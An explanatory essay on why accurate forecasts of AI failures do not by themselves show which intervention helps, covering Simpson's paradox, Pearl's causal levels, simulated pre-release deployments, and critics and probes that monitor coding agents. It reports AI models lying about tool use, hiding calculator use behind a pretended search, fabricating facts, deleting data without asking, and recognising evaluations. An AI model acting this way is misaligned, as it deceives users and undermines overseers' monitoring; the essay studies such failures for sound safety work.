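# Using predictive models of AI failures to choose interventions

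## What does a forecast of AI failures say, and what does choosing a fix require?

A failure forecaster is any model or procedure that predicts whether, or how often, an AI system will fail or misbehave. Some forecasters cover chatbots, and others cover agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, such as running commands or editing files. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, with its full record of steps. Runs often fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work with failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. A failing run can also use a lot of time and computing power before anybody learns how it ended. Developers therefore want warning of failures so that they can intervene. An intervention is a deliberate change to the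 system, its inputs or its use that aims to reduce failures.

Predicting failures and choosing an intervention are different tasks, because someone can predict a failure without knowing what causes it. In the invented case below, a fix that works is associated with failure in the records, so it looks like a warning sign.

### The checking step

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, 500 easy and 500 hard. It has an optional step in which it checks its work before submitting it. The operators turn this step on mostly where they expect trouble, in 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones.

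| Tasks | Checking off | Checking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 of 400 fail (10%) | 5 of 100 fail (5%) |
| Hard | 50 of 100 fail (50%) | 160 of 400 fail (40%) |
| All | 90 of 500 fail (18%) | 165 of 500 fail (33%) |

In the bottom row, tasks with checking on fail 33% of the time and tasks with checking off fail 18%. A forecast based only on whether checking is on would therefore beat guessing for as long as the operators kept their habits.

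If the checking step is on for every task, 5% of the 500 easy tasks fail (25) and 40% of the 500 hard tasks fail (200), for a total of 225 failures, or 22.5%. If the step is off for every task, 50 easy tasks and 250 hard tasks fail, for a total of 300, or 30%. Checking therefore prevents 75 failures per thousand tasks, but anyone who relied on the bottom row would turn it off.

The operators sent the checking step to the hard tasks, which fail more often with or without it. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause (the checking step) and the failure, and so makes them correlated. Statisticians call the reversal between the bottom row and the rows above it Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson. In his 1951 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* reproduces, 50% of patients do well with or without a medical treatment,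 yet treated men do better than untreated men, and treated women do better than untreated women.

Real forecasters often pick up patterns like this. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) point out in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that an algorithm may find a past hospital stay useful for predicting which heart patients will die, but nobody would propose to save lives by no longer admitting patients to hospital.

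### Seeing and doing

Each task in the example has two potential outcomes, Y₁ if checking is on and Y₀ if it is off, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. We can observe only one of them in a given run. The causal effect of checking is the failure rate if all 1,000 tasks were run with checking on, minus the rate if the same tasks were run with it off. This is the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀, which is 22.5% minus 30%, or −7.5 percentage points. The comparison in the bottom row gives +15 points because it compares different groups of tasks.

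Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, devised a notation that keeps the two comparisons apart. Let X be the state of the checking step. P(failure | X = on) is the share of failures among runs in which checking happened to be on. P(failure | do(X = on)) is the share that would fail if somebody reached in and switched checking on for every task, whatever the operators had in mind. Both quantities average the same two failure rates, 5% and 40%, and differ only in the weights. Of the runs with checking on, 20% are easy and 80% hard:

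P(failure | X = on) = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%

Of all the tasks, half are easy and half hard:

P(failure | do(X = on)) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

The second line applies a general formula from *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018): for a confounder Z, P(Y | do(X)) is the sum over z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z). The formula holds only if nothing besides Z influences both X and Y. Pearl stresses that in this simple case the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption, so estimating effects from records is harder than computing the sum.

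Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, and the checking step gives an example of each. At the level of association, we can ask how likely a run is to have failed, given that checking was on (33%). At the level of intervention, we can ask what share of tasks would fail if the operators switched checking on for every task (22.5%). At the level of counterfactuals, we can ask whether a particular hard task that ran without checking and failed would have succeeded with checking on.

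The table does not settle that last question, even for somebody who trusts every number in it. Half of all hard tasks fail without checking and 40% fail with it. Perhaps checking rescues one in five of the tasks that would have failed and harms none of the rest. Or perhaps it rescues every one of them and ruins four in five of the tasks that would have succeeded. Both stories produce exactly 50% and 40%. An experiment that ran each task once and tossed a coin for the checking step could not tell them apart either, since it would only measure the same two rates. What separates the stories is how Y₁ and Y₀ go together within a single task. (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) recasts all the levels in terms of potential outcomes, so the two vocabularies are interchangeable for present purposes.)

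Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Observations alone, however many there are, cannot establish the effects of actions. A second invented team has the same bottom row as the first, with failure rates of 33% with checking on and 18% with it off, but its operators toss a coin to decide whether checking is on. For this team, checking does cause failures, perhaps by leading the agent to abandon correct answers, and switching it on everywhere instead of nowhere would raise the failure rate from 18% to 33%. If the logs record only whether checking was on and whether the agent failed, the two teams have the same data but need opposite decisions.

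Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove the general result that if two possible states of the world generate the same data but differ in the quantity being estimated, no estimation method can converge on the right value in both. Other information helps, such as a record of difficulty, an experiment, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend, but more records of the same kind and a bigger model do not.

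### Three kinds of forecaster

One kind of forecaster estimates failure rates before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an older model, have the candidate model write new replies, and measure the rate of each type of misbehaviour in those replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports predictions for 20 types, registered before one release, and a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5-series releases. It also notes that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The only intervention the method tests is replacing one model with another on the same conversations. When it predicts a high rate of, say, lying about tools, it does not compare the candidate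 with the same candidate after a repair.

A critic is a model that works on a much smaller scale, watching an agent's run and predicting whether it will fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built one from a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labeled with how its run ended. During a new run, the critic outputs a probability of failure. A probability above the threshold for intervening, normally 0.6, counts as an alarm. Vasudev and colleagues tried two responses to an alarm. In one, the software undoes the agent's latest action and lets it try again. In the other, the action stands and the agent receives a warning that failure is likely. The agent could take at most 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene at most three times.

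A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a coming error, from a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues fitted linear probes (roughly, weighted sums of activations) to a model's activations after it had read a maths or coding problem but before it had written anything. The probes predicted whether the model would get the problem right, and the researchers used the predictions to route problems among several models. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) applies probes to agents at each round, to stop runs that are unlikely to succeed.

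Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, where a direction is a list of numbers of the same length as the activations. A probe also picks out a direction, which can be used for steering, but probing and steering belong to different levels of Pearl's scheme. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. Finding activations that predict refusal is association. Overwriting those activations and measuring whether the refusal rate changes is intervention. The question of what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt, when it in fact complied, is counterfactual. The association can also be confounded, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the probed activations and the refusal.

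### What the usual scores measure

Researchers mostly grade forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Recent papers on agents often report 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a small example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. Without looking at the runs, a predictor gives every run of the first task a score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs. The failure scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, it is 0.5 because every run has the same score.

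A forecaster is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the cases to which it assigns a 30% chance of failure should fail. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank failures above successes, which AUROC measures. In the checking example, 255 of the 1,000 tasks fail, so a forecaster that assigned 25.5% to every task would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

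Calibration and AUROC both compare predictions with outcomes under whatever practice was in force when the outcomes were recorded. Neither uses both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same cases, so neither can measure the effect of a change. For each of the two teams with the identical bottom row, the forecaster that outputs 33% when checking is on and 18% when it is off is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.60. Yet the effect of checking is −7.5 points for one team and +15 points for the other.

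Acting on the forecasts and then grading the forecaster again can also mislead us about whether the intervention helped. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a simple medical setting with two groups of patients. The same can happen with a checking step in place of the treatment. In this example, checking is off at first, and a forecaster that gives easy tasks a 10% chance of failure and hard tasks 50% is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.74. The operators then turn checking on for every task with a score above 30%, which means all the hard ones. Failures on hard tasks drop to 40% and overall failures drop from 30% to 25%, but the AUROC falls to 0.70 and the 50% forecast is now wrong. If checking had instead raised failures on hard tasks to 60%, the AUROC would have risen to 0.77.

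Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a forecaster that was calibrated before anyone acted on its forecasts stays calibrated afterwards only if nobody's treatment changed, or if treatment changed only where the change had no effect.

### The decisions, and the question

Developers, operators and engineers can respond to a forecast of AI failures in several ways. A developer can withhold a model from release. During a run, an operator can stop it, make the agent retry, or send the task to a human. Engineers can change the prompt or the tools, steer the model, or retrain it.

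Each possible fix is an intervention (a "do" in causal inference), and a large risk does not mean that acting on it will bring a large benefit. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong et al., 2022) describes lung cancer patients whose fast-growing tumours shorten their survival but also respond better to palliative radiotherapy. A doctor who sees an accurate model's prediction of short survival might reasonably decide that radiotherapy is not worth the burden, and so withhold it from the patients it helps most. The prediction was conditional on doctors treating patients as they always had, but the doctor would be using it to change the treatment.

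Hernán and colleagues allow an exception for systems whose rules are known. In Go, for example, a program can play out each possible move, so predicting the results is enough to choose a move. AI agents fall somewhere between Go and medicine. Developers can rerun an agent far more freely than doctors can repeat a patient's treatment, but they have no known rules from which to predict how the agent will behave under a new prompt.

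A forecaster estimates P(failure | what is observable about a case) under present practice. Someone choosing among interventions needs the probability of failure under each one, P(failure | do(a)), P(failure | do(b)) and so on, as well as the probability if nothing changes. If the decision is about a single run, they need these probabilities for cases like that one. The question is when they can use an accurate forecast to rank these probabilities well enough to decide, and what further evidence they need when they can't.

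## What do accurate failure forecasters learn?

Researchers forecast AI failures either by running the system and counting its failures or by fitting a model to records of past runs. Both methods can produce accurate forecasts, but a fitted model can score well by learning little more than which tasks are hard. A forecaster helps people choose between interventions only if it has learned about a factor that makes one intervention work better than another.

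### Forecasting misbehaviour by running the model

Williams and colleagues take the first approach with their simulated deployments. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for previously untracked kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, the researchers give a grader model (GPT-5 Thinking) fixed written instructions. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

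They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows and harmful responses to vulnerable users, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouragement of a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or making up a tool's results. Another form is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

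Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations in a two-week window that began a week after the release.

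The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first uses the previous model's rates, those of GPT-5.2, unchanged. The second uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. For each category, they fitted a line (on logarithmic scales) from earlier models' scores on these prompts to their rates in real use, then used it to estimate a rate for GPT-5.4. This second forecast covers only nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are types of disallowed content.

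Five of the categories show how much the quality of the forecasts varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
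| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have inferred from the old rate. It did badly on the last two rows, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Fabricated facts are statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its own reasoning that they are not. For both failures, the forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was above it. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast.

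For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues used a loss that is smaller the more probable a forecast made the actual counts. With a forecast rate p and K flagged replies out of N, the loss is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

On this measure, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66). Its advantage on lying about tools was almost the same size as its disadvantage on fabricated facts. It beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

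The simulation did better where behaviour had changed. In the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight. In the nine steadier categories, it was closer in only three. The result for the 11 categories is more relevant to choosing interventions, because an intervention is meant to change the rate. Over three successive releases, the simulation also predicted the right direction for 12 of 13 changes of this size in disallowed content, while predictions from the challenging prompts were right for seven.

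To find out where the errors came from, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again and compared the resulting rates with those in real use. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any gap had to come from the simulated environment. This gap caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This therefore seems to be mostly an engineering problem. The researchers think the main cause was a difference between the software they used to sample replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

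The simulation does seem realistic enough that the model cannot easily tell it from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and the measured rate is then a poor guide to what users will see. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all traditional tests as evaluations.

### Running the simulation again after a change

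A simulated deployment is close to an experiment because the conversations stay fixed while the model that answers them changes. Unlike with the checking step, people's habits don't determine which cases get which model. In Pearl's notation, the simulation estimates P(misbehaviour | do(model = candidate)) for the next reply in conversations like the sampled ones. The same procedure should work for any version of a system that a developer can run, including one with a new system prompt or extra training.

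OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how failure rates would change from GPT-5.5 to its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by simulating both models' replies to conversations from GPT-5.5's users. Comparing the two simulations removes errors that affect both equally. The comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and falls of roughly 40% in disallowed responses about mental health and about 30% in misrepresented work. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests, so chance could explain some of these predicted changes. It also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation.

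Agents are harder to simulate because their commands change files and depend on services outside the conversation. An unreleased model could also do real damage if it acted on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

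This kind of simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, although it covers only one release and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

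By contrast, a classifier trained only on past failures cannot forecast the effect of a change without either examples of the change or an assumption about what the change does not affect. If a classifier had been trained on GPT-5.2's conversations to predict which replies would contain lies about tools, its average forecast would have stayed near 65 per 100,000, even if it predicted those lies very well. None of its data would have come from the later model, which lied 207 times per 100,000.

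The simulation needs neither, but it has other limitations. It covers only a single reply, so it can miss problems that develop as users adapt to a new model. (In preliminary trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.) Rates in real use also change for reasons unrelated to a new release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts during those weeks complicate the comparison. Finally, a forecast rate doesn't explain why the misbehaviour happens, so developers can use the simulation to compare fixes they have already built, but not to find new ones.

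### What critics of coding agents pick up

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) asked whether critics that watch a coding agent's run in progress learn the signs that the run is going wrong. The paper opens with a toy world that has no such signs. Each run succeeds or fails at random, with odds that depend only on the model and on the issue, meaning the bug or request that the agent has to deal with. A model solves the easy half of the issues 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time.

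A score based only on whether the issue is hard has an AUROC of 0.90 here, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of two programming tasks. No score, including this one, can predict which of two runs on the same issue will fail, because that depends only on the coin flip.

Shi and Assunção tested whether real agents resemble this world using public records from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, had each attempted every issue once. The records gave 3,492 runs with known outcomes, of which 994 failed.

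Shi and Assunção gave their critics the record of a run after 10, 20 or 40 steps, either in full or only the last eight steps. Most critics were logistic regressions on the words in the record, but they also fine-tuned a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The critics' input never included the text of the issue or the name of the model. For the main results, they kept the 2,840 runs still going at step 20, since an operator can't intervene in a run that has ended.

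The critics were compared with two scores that ignore the run itself. The first, issue difficulty, is the share of 16 other models that failed the same issue. The second, model identity, scores each run by its model's failure rate on other issues. Issue difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for the critics.

Shi and Assunção then asked which pairs of failed and successful runs a critic ranks correctly. Of the 494,109 pairs in their test data, 99.66% compare runs on different issues, so the ordinary, or "pooled", AUROC almost entirely measures how well a critic tells issues apart.

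The remaining pairs compare two models on the same issue. A critic that only identifies which model has the worse overall record will rank a pair correctly when that model failed and incorrectly when the other one did. A critic that detects problems in the run itself should score above 0.5 on both kinds of pair.

| Score | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
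| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue difficulty | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model identity | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Critic, last eight steps | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Critic, full record | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The critics seem to work like a less precise version of the model-identity score. They were not given the model's identity, but the record of a run can reveal it. They did worse than chance whenever the stronger model failed.

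Shi and Assunção also added each critic's score to a predictor that already used issue difficulty and model identity. In all 18 versions they tried, the change in pooled AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, meaning its 90% confidence interval fell inside the ±0.02 margin they had set in advance. For the critic that read the full record, the change was −0.001.

This test alone would not be very convincing, because pairs from the same issue have so little weight in a pooled figure. A second test compared only runs on the same issue, to see whether the critic's score helped identify which had failed once the model was known. The score did not help in any version. For the same critic, the within-issue AUROC changed by −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.002.

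It is unclear how far this extends to better critics, because word counts are a crude summary of a debugging session and all the runs come from one benchmark and one agent framework. The difficulty score also can't be used on new issues, since it requires 16 other models to have attempted the issue already. Still, the comparison shows that a high pooled AUROC is not evidence that a critic has learned anything about the run.

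### Hard issues, weak models and bad runs

Shi and Assunção object to such critics because a run can fail for three reasons, each of which calls for a different action. The issue may be so hard that most models fail it. Another attempt will probably fail too, so the operator should stop the run or ask a human. The model may be too weak for an issue that better models can solve, in which case the operator should switch to a stronger one. Or it may be a bad run, where the model fails an issue that it solves at other times, and the operator should try again.

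Each of these three diagnoses is a claim about what would happen if the operator acted differently. Calling a failure a bad run, for example, means that the same model would probably succeed on a fresh attempt. A forecast that a run has an 80% chance of failing is compatible with any of the three diagnoses, so a critic could predict every failure correctly without giving the operator a reason to prefer one response over another.

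The toy world shows how many retries this can waste. Of 1,000 runs, 500 fail, 450 of them on hard issues and 50 on easy ones. The difficulty score flags only the hard issues. Retrying those 450 failures fixes 45 of them, because an attempt on a hard issue succeeds one time in ten. Retrying the 50 failures on easy issues would also fix 45, with a ninth as many retries.

The result is worse if the score flags runs before they finish, because it then flags all 500 runs on hard issues, including the 50 that would have succeeded. Restarting all of them rescues 45 failures but loses 45 successes, so the net gain is zero.

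Real critics partly share this fault. Between 64% and 82% of the variance in their scores was between issues, and the rest was between runs on the same issue. A high score therefore mostly indicates a hard issue, where a retry is least likely to work. Shi and Assunção see the same pattern in Fail-Fast, an earlier system that restarted runs it expected to fail and gained very little.

The three causes overlap. Even on the hard issues in the toy world, one attempt in ten succeeds, so a failure on one of them is partly luck. The three labels only roughly summarize how likely each possible action is to succeed.

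### Switching models and trying again

Developers often justify switching between models by pointing to the "oracle gap", the share of issues that at least one model solves minus the share that the best single model solves. A large gap seems to show that models have different strengths, so that sending each issue to the right one would solve more issues.

Two models can solve more issues together than the better one solves alone, even when the better one is the best choice for every issue. Suppose model A solves each issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6, independently. At least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88, 18 points more than A alone. This gap comes entirely from having a second attempt, since A is more likely than B to solve every issue. Running A twice raises the probability of at least one success further, to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91.

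Among the seven real models, the best solved 76.8% of issues and at least one solved 86.8%, an oracle gap of 10 points. Shi and Assunção asked how large a gap chance would produce if no model had a talent for particular issues. They simulated outcomes with the Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing that gives each model a single ability a and each issue a single difficulty d:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

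In this simulation, the models rank in the same order on every issue, so a weaker model succeeds where a stronger one fails only by luck. The researchers also tried a variant in which some issues separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. Neither the gap nor the number of these lucky successes was significantly larger in the real data than in the simulated data, with either the seven models or a larger set of 23. This does not prove that models lack special strengths, because the researchers have not yet measured how large a strength must be for their method to detect it.

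Choosing a model for each issue in advance also produced no measurable gain. Shi and Assunção trained a router, a program that reads a new issue's text and picks the model most likely to solve it. The router's picks solved 0.41 percentage points more issues than the best single model (95% interval −1.83 to 2.85). By contrast, passing every failed issue to one fixed second model gained 6.91 points (4.67 to 9.15).

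Shi and Assunção attribute the second gain to the extra attempt, because the policy makes no choice that depends on the issue. This is plausible, but each model had run only once per issue in these records, so they could not check whether a second attempt by the same model would have gained as much. The figure also depends on perfect failure detection. Switching among the seven models could not have fixed 448 of the 994 failures, because those were on 64 issues that none of the models solved.

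The analysis of repeated attempts used a different set of public records, in which two Llama models (with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters) had each tried 522 issues at least four times. The issue accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Specialisation, meaning that a particular model suits a particular issue, accounted for 4.6%.

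The models specialise to some extent. When the weaker model beat the stronger one in one half of the runs on an issue, it also won in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance. But it won in both halves on only about 15 of the 522 issues. Even choosing a model for each issue based on past runs on that same issue gained only 0.09 points on new runs.

The 42% suggests that retrying could help, because it means many failures are bad runs. It does not show that anyone could predict a bad run, since the variation between runs may be random. The figures also come from two older, fairly weak models, and the split could be different for current ones.

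### Repeated attempts by the same model

The cleanest way to find out whether a critic has learned about the run is to have one model attempt the same task many times, then compare its failures with its successes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this with several public collections of runs. The two largest contain 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models and 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a larger and stronger model. They call the result the within-task AUROC. The pooled figure is then a weighted average:

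pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC for all other pairs

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model on the same task, and it was never larger than 0.00068. At that weight, if a critic went from guessing to perfectly telling apart the runs in these pairs and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC, the usual score, would rise by 0.00034, which is too little to notice.

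A predictor that used only the failure rates of each task's other runs reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the Llama runs, but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Critics that read the run had a much lower pooled AUROC and only a slightly higher within-task AUROC, which was 0.54 after five turns of a Llama run. On Qwen3-Coder runs, the critics' within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.

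Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested critics built by other teams. One, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the Qwen3-Coder runs before the agent had taken any action, so its predictions can only have reflected the task. After five steps, its within-task AUROC was still between 0.45 and 0.52. Probes of the models' activations did little better than chance early on.

Part of the published success of critics may come from a subtler mistake. Researchers sometimes test a critic on a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first quarter. This cut-off depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows until the run is over, so it leaks that length to the critic, and length is related to failure. One critic had an AUROC of 0.63 when tested at the 25% mark, but 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns with about the same amount to read.

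There was still some information specific to the run, and it grew as the run went on. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. It was also higher for weaker agents. Across 17 models on another benchmark, it was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so this is only a correlation, but if it holds, the strongest agents would be harder to monitor this way.

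In both studies, pooled scores mostly reflect the difficulty of the task. Shi and Assunção found no measurable information about the run beyond the issue and the model, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a little, mainly late in a run and in weak agents. These results are reasonably consistent, because Shi and Assunção mostly tested recent models partway through their runs.

The studies also measure slightly different things. Shi and Assunção's same-issue pairs compare two different models, so a critic can do well on them by recognising the weaker model. Their figure of 0.60 is therefore not comparable with a within-task AUROC of 0.60 from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, who hold the model fixed. The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because Wesley Assunção co-wrote both and both use public runs by Llama models.

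Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated a developer with 500 tasks and a fixed budget of 2 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), using token counts and outcomes from recorded runs. The developer solved 53 tasks on average by giving each task its turn, and about 167 by starting with the tasks expected to take the fewest tokens to solve, judging by another model's success rates. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the ranking used each task's average token count, which a developer would not know beforehand.

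Adding a critic that stops unpromising runs gave no further gain in a similar simulation with a second model. The researchers then simulated hypothetical critics of known accuracy to find how accurate a critic would have to be for stopping runs to help. The threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real critics scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when tested early in a run.

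## When is a forecast enough to decide on?

A forecast is enough when the person deciding already knows what the action will do and is unsure only about what will happen without it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. Whether someone who sees clouds should take an umbrella depends on how likely rain is. Whether a policymaker in a drought should pay for a rain dance depends on whether dancing brings rain, which even a perfect weather forecast would not settle.

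They separate the two with a formula for how the payoff changes with the action:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

Here X₀ is the action, Y is the outcome (rain), and π is the payoff, which depends on both. The term ∂π/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the payoff if the outcome stays the same. Its size depends on Y, because an umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The other term multiplies how much the payoff changes with the outcome, ∂π/∂Y, by how much the action changes the outcome, ∂Y/∂X₀. This last factor is a causal effect, which can't be obtained from a prediction of Y.

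An umbrella doesn't change the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the prediction term remains. The only value of a rain dance is any rain it brings, which makes ∂π/∂X₀ zero and leaves only the causal term. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like carrying an umbrella prediction policy problems. For these, a forecaster may use any pattern that predicts well, even if it isn't causal.

Stopping an agent's run to save money is close to an umbrella decision. Suppose finishing the run would cost another $2 and a success is worth $10. Stopping saves $2 but gives up $10 times the chance of success, so it is worth it when the chance of failure is above 80%. The operator needs an accurate probability for this run, which is hard to get, but doesn't need to know why the run is failing.

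### Futile operations

Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful, recovery takes months, and the benefit builds up over years, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon after. They used the records of 98,090 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who had the operation in 2010. About 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. They left deaths in the first month out of the prediction target because the surgery itself may have caused some of them, and they wanted a pure prediction problem.

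The researchers fitted a model with 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in the period. The researchers then simulated reassigning these patients' operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk who had not received one. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who, by the paper's count, would have lived.

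The calculation depends on one causal assumption, that high-risk patients do not benefit unusually much from the operation while they live. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this indirectly. They found that higher-risk patients had not had noticeably more doctor visits for joint pain, physiotherapy or joint injections than lower-risk patients. The check matters because the assumption can fail. The lung cancer patients in van Amsterdam and colleagues' paper, for example, die sooner but respond better to radiotherapy.

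An umbrella also has a causal effect, since it keeps its owner dry. Kleinberg and colleagues can leave that effect out of the problem only because everybody knows what it is. For most responses to a forecast of AI failure, the size of the effect is unknown in advance.

### When to send a case to a human

Suppose an operator can send an agent's work to a human reviewer before it takes effect. Let p be the probability that the work fails without review, L the loss from a failure, c the cost of a review, and e the share of failures that review prevents. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the operator pays c and still suffers the failures that get past the reviewer, for a total of c + p(1 − e)L. Review pays when the second amount is smaller:

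c + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves c < epL, so review pays when

p > c / (eL)

If a review costs $10 and a failure costs $100, a reviewer who catches every failure (e = 1) is worth using whenever the risk is above 10%, which is the umbrella rule. The threshold rises to 20% if the reviewer catches half of the failures, and to 100% if the reviewer catches one in ten, so in that case review is never worth its cost.

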